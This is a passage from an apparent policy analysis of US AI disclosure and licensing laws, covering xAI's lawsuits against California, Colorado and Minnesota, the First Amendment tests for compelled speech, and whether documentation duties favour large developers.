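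An outsider had no right to demand an order under this procedure. The closest equivalent was the verification organisation's duty to refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. A rival with a weak accusation would have had to convince either that organisation or the Secretary. Even if the rival succeeded, the order would end on a fixed date unless the government kept finding reasons to extend it.

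The 45-day order is the weak point because it requires the least evidence. An official who disliked a company could use one to spoil a launch, then let the order lapse before anyone proved that the risk wasn't real. The rapid hearing reduces that danger, though the company would have to prepare for it while its model was suspended.

This procedure also has a drawback, because a risk can be grave without being imminent. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined "imminent catastrophic risk" only as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A Secretary who read that narrowly might allow a model's release while the evidence was still ambiguous, whereas MONITOR would make the developer wait.

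### Delay measured in model releases

A two-month delay matters more for an AI model than for a railway, because two months can separate one generation of AI products from the next, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The table compares possible delays with that interval.

| Source of the wait | Length | OpenAI release intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal access under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | 0.5 |
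| Preliminary emergency order, July FRONTIER Act | Up to 45 days | 0.7 |
| Preliminary order followed by one final order | Up to 135 days | 2.2 |
| FDA deadline for answering a petition about a generic drug | 150 days | 2.5 |
| Stay after a patent suit | Up to 30 months | 15 |
| Environmental review to end of appeal, on average | 4.2 years | 25 |

Even the FDA's deadline, which Congress introduced to prevent delay, would be too slow for a frontier model. After waiting 150 days, a developer would be selling a product two generations old. It might abandon the release and submit its next model instead, and an opponent could then try to delay that one too. If AI developers needed a document accepted before release, the regulator would need deadlines measured in weeks and enough staff to meet them without approving models carelessly.

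Speed also makes delay more tempting. Suppose a rival would gain $2 million for each day that a competitor's new model stayed off the market. (The figure is invented.) A 45-day suspension would be worth $90 million. If a technical dossier that might provoke one cost $1 million, the rival would need only a

$1 million ÷ $90 million = 1.1%

chance of success to break even. This is much the same bargain that ViroPharma had.

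A drug company that opposes a generic manufacturer's application rarely needs an approval that the manufacturer could oppose in turn. Under a licensing law, by contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would each seek approval every few months, and a company that objected to a competitor's model in September could expect an objection to its own by November. Each company would have to weigh that retaliation before objecting, and for the largest developers it might do more damage than any fine. It would do little to deter a campaign group, which has no models to release, or a rival that was falling behind and had no launch to protect.

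The bills' sponsors would reasonably object that requiring approval before release is meant to cause some delay. If a government test shows that a model can escape its controls, a three-month wait is enforcement, no matter who profits from it. A wait is harder to justify when it lasts because reviewers haven't finished reading the documents. Congress has not yet had to face that problem for AI, and it would not face it soon under the SAFE AI Act, because most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, about the time OpenAI takes to make nine releases.

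## Lawsuits by AI developers against the disclosure laws

Developers can also sue to delay disclosure. A company can sue the state before a document is due, argue that the disclosure requirement is unconstitutional, and ask for a preliminary injunction. If the judge grants one, the company may keep the information private for years, even if it eventually loses the case.

Most of these suits rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts usually treat even a brief loss of free-speech rights as irreparable harm, so a company seeking a quick order against a disclosure law mainly has to show that it is likely to win. Its chances depend heavily on which legal test the judge applies.

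### Three tests for compelled speech

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law dictates what somebody must say. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe two easier tests for commercial speech, the category that includes advertising.

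Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), requires a substantial state interest and a law that directly advances it without being more extensive than necessary. A state can win under this test, but it needs some evidence that the disclosure does any good.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about a product or service if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws that qualify for this test.

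Judges have disagreed more often about which required disclosures *Zauderer* covers since *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). In that case the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required at centres run by opponents of abortion, because abortion is controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, later blocked a cancer warning about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. But it let Berkeley require shops to warn customers about carrying a phone in a pocket.

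*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how much the choice of test can matter. California's AB 587 required social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech and disinformation. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement.

The appeals judges thought that a platform's existing terms and moderation policies might count as commercial speech. But AB 587 also required companies to describe their practices in categories the state had chosen, many of them politically charged, and the judges concluded that this would force a company to reveal its opinions on those subjects. In February 2025 California settled with X, agreeing not to enforce the disputed reporting requirements and to pay some of X's legal fees.

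The Ninth Circuit also applied strict scrutiny in 2024 to block a California rule that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the judges objected to making businesses give opinions on which content might harm children. AI safety laws could face a similar objection because they also require developers to assess risks and describe how to reduce them.

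### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The leading AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law on training data. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material.

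AB 2013 reaches much further than SB 53. It has no minimum company size, and it applies to systems released since January 2022, including free ones. But it contains no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, and its Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to do so, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

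xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It made three main claims.

- **Speech.** xAI argued that California was forcing it to speak about how it builds its Grok models and that strict scrutiny should apply. It pointed to the law's exemptions for security, aircraft and defence systems, and to a legislative analysis that mentioned biased data.
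- **Trade secrets.** The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. xAI called AB 2013 "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, reports.
- **Vagueness.** xAI said that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point" and did not make clear how much detail a high-level summary needed.

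Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his order at length. He decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. The phrase about bias had come from a labour group that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. The law did not tell xAI how its models should answer questions.

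Bernal was inclined to think the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court had rarely applied it outside misleading advertising. Applying intermediate scrutiny, he found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the summaries. But he thought further evidence might show that they were of little use, or that the state had demanded more than it needed. xAI therefore had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough for an injunction.

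The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bernal accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret. On xAI's argument that the law was vague, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint, and that the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a list of required topics.

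### The arguments on appeal

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. Its best speech argument begins with the Supreme Court's usual definition of commercial speech, which is speech that does no more than propose a transaction. A page about training data does not offer anyone anything for sale. xAI also argued that *Zauderer* should apply only to misleading advertising, and that two of the twelve topics go beyond bare facts, because they ask how the data serve the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned them.

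xAI's trade-secret argument is more persuasive than the early ruling might suggest. In its reply brief, xAI said that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. For example, a competitor that learned which archive had made a model better at legal work could license the same archive. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that the law also covers models released before it passed, which could strengthen the claim. A company that assembled its data in 2023 had less reason to expect that it would have to describe the data publicly.

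California answered that the summaries contain facts that help consumers compare products. "That is classic commercial speech," its lawyers wrote in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). They added that xAI still had not identified a particular secret it would have to reveal.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and groups, compared the summaries to ingredient labels. It pointed out that xAI's lawyer had compared training data to ingredients while arguing about trade secrets at the February hearing. It also answered xAI's complaint that the company had no economic motive to publish, arguing that drug companies have no economic motive to list side effects either, but courts still treat those warnings as commercial speech.

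Both sides cited the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, which upheld an Oregon law requiring drug manufacturers to report pricing information. xAI said that case was different because the manufacturers reported to an agency, not directly to the public. The nonprofit replied that the agency then publishes the information unless it is a trade secret. That is a good answer on whether the speech is commercial, but the trade secret exception helps xAI's property claim because AB 2013 has no similar exception.

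The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supported California. It argued for a relaxed test when a law gives people accurate information about commercial products, according to Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*. A group of AI researchers said that undisclosed training data could hide "benchmark contamination", in which a model has already seen the questions used to test it. Contamination can make a product look better than it is, which is a stronger reason for disclosure than general curiosity.

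California is in a difficult position because it needs the summaries to be vague enough to protect trade secrets but detailed enough to help consumers. OpenAI's disclosure covers all its systems together and lists broad categories such as public material, partner data, user information and synthetic data. If that satisfies the law, xAI would lose very little by complying, but a customer comparing two models wouldn't learn much from the disclosures. xAI faces a milder version of this problem, because it says the information is valuable to rivals but of doubtful value to consumers. Both claims could be true, since rivals know much more about building models.

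At the Ninth Circuit's hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The law is weak on this point because the summary must address the twelve topics but is not limited to them. As of 28 November the court had not issued a decision, according to Popular AI, and Bernal had paused the rest of the case until it did.

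xAI's suit has not delayed AB 2013, which has remained in force. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries in or before January, and xAI has published one that also names only broad groups. Even if xAI won an injunction, it would probably be the only company excused, because it challenged the law only as applied to itself. Its competitors would still have to publish, which could give xAI a small commercial advantage.

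Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad First Amendment ruling could also threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported California, thought xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but worth worrying about because so much depended on the outcome.

### The climate-disclosure ruling

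Nine days before the xAI hearing, a different panel of Ninth Circuit judges decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws from 2023. SB 253, which Scott Wiener wrote two years before SB 53, requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

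The Ninth Circuit judges let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2). These reports contain facts about the company that investors can use, so the judges treated them as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. They credited studies in which similar rules had reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). They did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test also applied.

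The judges blocked the rule on Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers, customers and others outside the company's direct control. The majority considered disclosing these emissions noncommercial speech because it mostly concerns other people's conduct. Companies would have had to collect data from their suppliers or rely on industry averages, and the judges doubted that the resulting figures would be accurate or useful enough to justify the requirement under strict scrutiny.

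SB 261 also failed. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges distinguished factual reports of past emissions from the predictions SB 261 required about future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage. Companies would also have had to say how climate change should affect their business strategy. The judges saw both requirements as calling for value-laden opinions on a political subject, and thought California could have encouraged voluntary reports instead.

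All three judges agreed to block SB 261, and one would also have blocked SB 253 (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The ruling is preliminary. The trial judge must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If it cannot, California could lose the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit allowed.

*Sanchez* weakens xAI's case. A Ninth Circuit panel normally has to follow an earlier panel's published decision, and the panel in this climate case accepted that a report can be commercial speech even if it does not offer anything for sale. A developer's account of the data it used seems much closer to a company's report of its own emissions than to a report of its suppliers' emissions. But the judges in *Sanchez* had evidence that the reports worked. California may eventually need to show that somebody benefits from training-data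 summaries, and OpenAI's summary is so general that it would not help the state much.

### Which parts of SB 53 are most exposed

SB 53 imposes some duties like those the Ninth Circuit has allowed and others that look more like the ones it has blocked. The table gives the closest comparison for each duty.

| Duty under SB 53 | Closest duty in an earlier case | Result of that case | Risk to the SB 53 duty |
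|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Allowed | Low |
| Summarise the results of tests and the role of outside evaluators | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Allowed | Fairly low |
| Report critical safety incidents to officials | Oregon's drug-price reports | Allowed | Low |
| Publish a framework on topics the state has chosen | Content-moderation reports in *X Corp.* | Blocked | Moderate |
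| Assess how a model might contribute to a catastrophe | Climate-risk reports under SB 261 | Blocked | Moderate to high |

The catastrophic-risk assessments are the most open to challenge because they require predictions. A challenger could argue that the risk of an AI model escaping human control is at least as disputed as the financial risks of climate change. The glyphosate case suggests that a disclosure requirement can lose the protection of *Zauderer* because of scientific disagreement alone.

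California would have a good reply, since SB 261 required companies to forecast politics and public opinion, while a frontier developer mostly has to test and describe its own product. The legislature defined catastrophe largely by deaths and dollar losses, which leaves less room for ideology. Developers also choose their own thresholds and wording, unlike the social media companies in *X Corp.*, and many had written safety frameworks before they were required to.

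Under strict scrutiny, the state could easily show that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. It would have more trouble showing that the public needs to see the documents, since officials could collect them confidentially. If a court decided that confidential collection was enough, California could still supervise developers, but groups such as the Midas Project could no longer compare what a company promised with what it did. The voluntary frameworks would not be an adequate substitute, because a company could withdraw one as soon as it became inconvenient.

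A trade-secret claim against SB 53 would be weaker than the one against AB 2013 because SB 53 has a redaction rule, which Sokhansanj calls a safety valve.

A company asking a court to suspend SB 53 would also have to explain why it had waited almost a year. xAI published its own frontier framework on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. A judge refused a preliminary injunction in September 2026, mainly because xAI had sued nearly three months after the ban passed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed, and gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported in October that the company had since succeeded in blocking the ban.

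New York's RAISE Act would be easier to challenge because it has not yet taken effect. New York and Illinois are also outside the Ninth Circuit, so judges there could find *Sanchez* persuasive but would not have to follow it.

### The challenge to Colorado's AI law

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over SB 24-205, often called the Colorado AI Act. The law concerned discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to give their customers documentation about each system's data, limits and known risks. Businesses using the systems had to assess the systems' effects.

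xAI's First Amendment claim was broader than the one in California. It argued that Colorado was compelling disclosures and also pressing it to change Grok's answers to fit the state's views on discrimination. Simply describing a dataset would not require a developer to change a model, so a victory in Colorado would not necessarily have helped xAI against AB 2013.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and his executive order singled out Colorado's law for criticism. The department joined xAI's case in late April. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it restricted practices with unequal effects on different groups but exempted efforts to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

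The Justice Department later backed xAI in Minnesota too (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Federal support makes these suits more threatening to a state. A company may drop a case that becomes too expensive, but the federal government has its own lawyers and can pursue a political aim even when the company has little money at stake.

Within days of the federal intervention, Colorado agreed not to enforce SB 24-205 for the time being, and the court paused the case. In May the legislature replaced the law with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and the required impact assessments. It keeps some documentation duties and requires businesses to tell people when they use automated systems in important decisions.

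xAI got much of what it wanted without a ruling, but its lawsuit was probably not the main cause. Governor Jared Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law in 2024. Legislators tried to rewrite it in 2025, failed to agree, and postponed it from February to June 2026, all before xAI sued. The suit and the federal intervention may have made them readier to compromise. The enforcement pause itself did not cost the public any time, because Colorado replaced the law before it was due to start.

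### How long the laws were delayed

The table counts delay from each duty's original start date to 5 December 2026, unless the duty started earlier or has a new date.

| Law or duty | Original start | Delay | Who caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013, training data | 1 January 2026 | None | Nobody; the trial judge refused an injunction |
| California AB 587, content-moderation reports | 1 January 2024 | None at first; blocked after eight months and then abandoned | Ninth Circuit, then a settlement |
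| California SB 253, Scope 1 and 2 | 30 June 2026 | Just over four months | State regulator |
| California SB 253, Scope 3 | 2027 | None yet, but blocked before it started | Ninth Circuit |
| California SB 261, climate risk | 1 January 2026 | Eleven months and continuing | Ninth Circuit |
| Colorado AI Act | 1 February 2026 | Five months, then six more until its replacement starts | Legislature |

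The state regulator moved the SB 253 deadline to August, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025), and then to 10 November. Lawsuits therefore caused only part of the delay. Companies that want delay can also lobby the legislature or the regulator without having to persuade a judge that the law is probably unconstitutional.

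That requirement makes a hopeless claim much less useful here than it was for the drug companies that filed petitions against generic rivals. The climate suit was not misuse by the payoff test, since all three judges thought the claim against SB 261 would probably succeed. xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is not obviously misuse either, since Bernal thought xAI might win and the company has so far gained no delay from the suit.

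The SB 261 case still shows how a weaker claim could delay a disclosure law. The trial judge refused to block the law in August 2025. That November, six weeks before the first reports were due, the Ninth Circuit suspended the law in a short order, and the court did not publish its reasons for almost a year. If the judges had then ruled for California, the companies would still have delayed the law by almost a year.

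Such a pause delays one climate report, since companies publish those every two years, but at OpenAI's recent pace a similar pause in SB 53 could cover five or six model releases. Benjamin Rashkovich, a lawyer on the nonprofit's brief in the xAI case, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". Developers would probably still publish something during a pause, as they did before SB 53, but California could not fine them for breaking their promises.

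## Whether documentation duties favour the largest companies

A large company can gain from a documentation duty without suing anyone or delaying a release. If the work costs every developer about the same, it takes a bigger share of a small company's budget. Large companies could also gain by having their existing practices written into law, learning something useful from rivals' documents, or suing smaller rivals over safety claims.

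### What the documents cost

A fixed cost holds back small companies only if it is large enough to affect their decisions. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what it costs to comply with SB 53, so the best available figures are estimates for other AI rules.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) costed a draft of the European law that was stricter than the final version. It assumed that a developer would assign five extra people to internal tests for several months, pay for an outside evaluation, and set up documentation and quality management. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total was

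€644,042 + €410,201 + €360,000 = €1.41 million,

or about $1.6 million at $1.15 to the euro. A model trained with a hundredth of the computing power would still cost €0.82 million, so most of the cost is fixed.

The table applies the $1.6 million figure to three companies. Anthropic's revenue is the annualized figure reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). The other two companies are hypothetical.

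| Company | Annual revenue | Cost of one model, if every developer had the full duty | Cost with SB 53's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | $65 billion | 0.0025% of revenue | 0.0025% |
| Developer just above the revenue threshold | $500 million | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Start-up | $10 million | 16% | Close to zero |

Without thresholds, the start-up's burden as a share of revenue would be 6,500 times Anthropic's. With them, the share for the developer just above the revenue threshold is still about 130 times Anthropic's, but it is only a third of one per cent.

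The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to keep its cost estimate low, although using San Francisco salaries and allowing for a failed first evaluation both raised it. Testing has also become more elaborate since 2023. If the true cost were ten times the estimate, the company at the threshold would pay about 3% of its revenue for each model, which could affect how often it released one. The audits that Illinois requires from 2028 will add an unknown amount to the cost.

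Other estimates are lower. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers of advanced models and estimated that these would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is 333 hours per company, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, each company would pay about $33,500. Three trade groups said that the department had badly underestimated the hours. Germany's statistical office estimated that complying with the European rules for a high-risk AI system would cost roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

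Official estimates of paperwork are often inaccurate. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. He also asked three chatbots to estimate the work, and most of their answers were higher than the official figures, but this is weak evidence because their answers were also guesses.

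### Who the thresholds still catch

Comparing the cost of documentation with revenue can exaggerate the burden on a start-up that has raised a lot of money but has no customers yet. The Future Society estimated that building a model trained with 10^26 floating-point operations took an investment of nearly €2 billion, so the documents would add only 0.07% to the cost.

That comparison assumes that the developer buys its own chips. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, The Future Society put the investment at €234 million, while the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training at tens of millions of euros. Documenting such a model would cost about €980,000, which is 0.4% of the €234 million investment or 2% of a €50 million training budget.

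The lower training cost matters more in Europe, where the duties for models with systemic risk have no revenue threshold. A European start-up with €20 million in revenue would spend almost 5% of it documenting one such model.

Fast-growing companies might seem to be at risk from California's revenue threshold, but the law gives them some time. In October 2025, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, reported that Anthropic's annual revenue pace had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. Suppose another developer started January at a pace of $100 million a year and grew as quickly. By the end of December its pace would be

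$100 million × 7^(12/9) = $1.3 billion,

but it would have earned only about $480 million during the year. SB 53 looks at revenue in the previous calendar year, so this company would avoid the heavier duties for another twelve months.

The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large carmaker could face the full duties. An expert group convened by Governor Newsom had warned that company-size tests might cover established firms that were only experimenting with AI.

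The rule is less clear for companies that adapt other developers' models. Many start-ups build on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run or change. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that the computing total includes the original training, later fine-tuning and other material changes. A start-up that modified a very large open model might therefore have to work out how much of the original developer's computing counts as its own. Business groups asked the legislature to clarify this. Even if the start-up counted as a frontier developer, its low revenue would limit its duties to publishing basic facts and reporting critical incidents.

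A small supplier that falls below the statutory thresholds can still take on duties through a contract. A large developer that promises strict security in its framework may require its data suppliers and testing contractors to keep logs, pass security checks or accept audits. A bank that buys an AI product from a start-up may ask for documents like those that OpenAI publishes. Nobody has measured how often this happens under the frontier laws, but contracts are probably the most likely way for the laws' costs to reach small companies.

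The thresholds could also change. From January 2027, California's technology department must advise the legislature each year on updating the definitions, and National Law Review expects them to expand. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's law gives regulators direct power to make rules.

### Rules copied from the leading laboratories

Rules based on incumbents' practices favour incumbents if newcomers would otherwise have chosen a cheaper, equally effective method. There is good evidence that SB 53 follows existing practice. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" by companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed.

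There is much less evidence that documentation duties shut any company out. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and methods, so a newcomer does not have to copy Anthropic's. A newcomer must still describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest companies will have the most influence over that consensus. But describing an approach costs little compared with having to install a particular system.

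In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to working with the federal government's testing centre. The proposal would have saved OpenAI from duplicating work, but would have helped a rival less if it had chosen a different approach.

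Large companies do not always want the same rules, though. Meta refused to sign the European Code, and its head of global affairs said the Code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

### Reading a rival's documents

Under the state laws, most of the useful information goes from large companies to small ones. OpenAI has to publish its framework and risk summaries, while a start-up can read them without publishing its own. The start-up can copy a testing method, learn which safeguards failed, or show customers a competitor's bad results.

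The information in published safety documents would favour the largest companies only if they learned more from one another's documents than smaller rivals could learn from all of them. A start-up may lack the staff or computing power to use what it reads. But developers can redact trade secrets, so the published versions should contain little that would help a rival build a better model. xAI's objection to naming its data sources is stronger.

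Anthropic has argued that sharing safety research and test results "strengthens rather than weakens our work". It has an interest in saying so, but it published detailed system cards when no state required them, which suggests it did not expect to lose much.

### Suing a rival over its safety claims

SB 53 does not let a company sue a competitor over a misleading framework, but the federal Lanham Act may. Section 43(a) lets a company sue a rival for a false or misleading factual claim in "commercial advertising or promotion". The company must show that the claim was likely to influence buyers and to reduce its own sales or damage its reputation. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court confirmed that consumers cannot sue under this section, so it is mainly a tool for businesses.

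A rival suing for false advertising does not have to prove that the advertiser lied deliberately. SB 53's exception for statements made in good faith would not protect a developer in such a suit, and following a disclosure law might not either. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), POM, a pomegranate juice company, challenged the label of a Coca-Cola drink that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed even though federal rules governed juice labels. A jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016, eight years after POM sued.

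Like a shareholder, a competitor suing an AI developer would need to identify a specific, testable statement to succeed, such as "our model blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons". It would also have to show that the statement was advertising. A federal appeals court made this harder in *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), when it refused to let a drug company sue over the conclusions of a scientific article about competing treatments for premature babies. A developer could compare its system card to that article, particularly if it described its test methods in the card. The comparison would be less convincing if the developer put the same score in its launch advertisement.

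In defending its training-data law, California argues that the required summaries are commercial speech. If courts took the same view of safety documents, a developer's competitor would be closer to showing that a false statement in one was advertising, though it would still have to prove that the developer was promoting its product.

No leading AI developer appears to have brought such a suit over a rival's safety framework or system card. A large company could outspend a small one in such a case, as in any commercial lawsuit. But the state laws require large developers to make most of the statements a rival might attack, so a start-up that publishes nothing gives rivals less to sue over. If a future law required approval before release, a large company that wanted to slow down a start-up might prefer to send objections to the regulator, as drug companies did with generics.

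### The evidence from Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that paperwork can help large technology companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It applies to almost every organisation that handles the personal data of people in Europe. Small firms are exempt from some record-keeping, but not from the regulation as a whole.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers, and a standard measure of concentration in the supplier market had risen by 17%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google and Facebook.

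The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The study measured how many websites used each supplier, not the suppliers' revenue. It also compared the same sites before and after the GDPR took effect, so other changes at the time could have contributed. But the drop was sudden and is hard to explain without the law.

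*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, so losing them probably did little harm. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular.

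The app study's main weakness is the lack of a good comparison group. An app offered worldwide could have European users, so nearly every app was potentially affected. Google also tightened its technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which could explain part of the drop.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in European and American technology start-ups before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the United States, weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6%, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. But the paper's first version covered only about four months under the GDPR, and an American investment boom would produce the same gap even if nothing had changed in Europe.

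*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) found that companies more exposed to the European market lost about 8% of their profits on average. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much, while the largest ones had no significant loss. The paper estimated each company's exposure from its country's and industry's trade with Europe and did not measure companies' spending on compliance.

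All four studies have weaknesses, but they use different data and their results are mostly consistent. So the GDPR very likely hurt small technology firms more than large ones, at least for a while.

SB 53 will not necessarily do the same. The GDPR restricted companies' use of personal data, an important input for advertising businesses, whereas SB 53 does not restrict the use of data or computing power. The GDPR also covered millions of small firms, while the American frontier laws impose their full duties on perhaps a dozen companies. The app study in particular is weak evidence about these laws, because they exempt the companies most like the study's small app developers.

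The supplier study is more relevant. Websites may have dropped small suppliers because they thought a well-known company was more likely to comply. A bank choosing an AI model could similarly prefer a developer with a published framework and an auditor's report to a start-up with neither. The exemption would then save the start-up money, but the start-up might lose customers. It could publish a framework voluntarily, but it would then have to pay for the work.

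The GDPR is a closer guide to the European AI Act, where Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model.

### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or some of its companies, bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

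A week after the accusation, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

His point about the exemption is stronger than the one about customers, because a company trying to hold back start-ups would not normally ask legislators to exempt them. Some start-ups are customers that build products on Anthropic's models, but others train competing models, and Anthropic could benefit from a law that hurt only those competitors.

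Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, Kahn reports. In a post on X defending the company, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". Sacks then warned that a regulatory agency for AI would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn compared AI developers with restaurants in San Francisco, which still has more than 3,000 of them even though chains probably find food-safety rules easier to meet.

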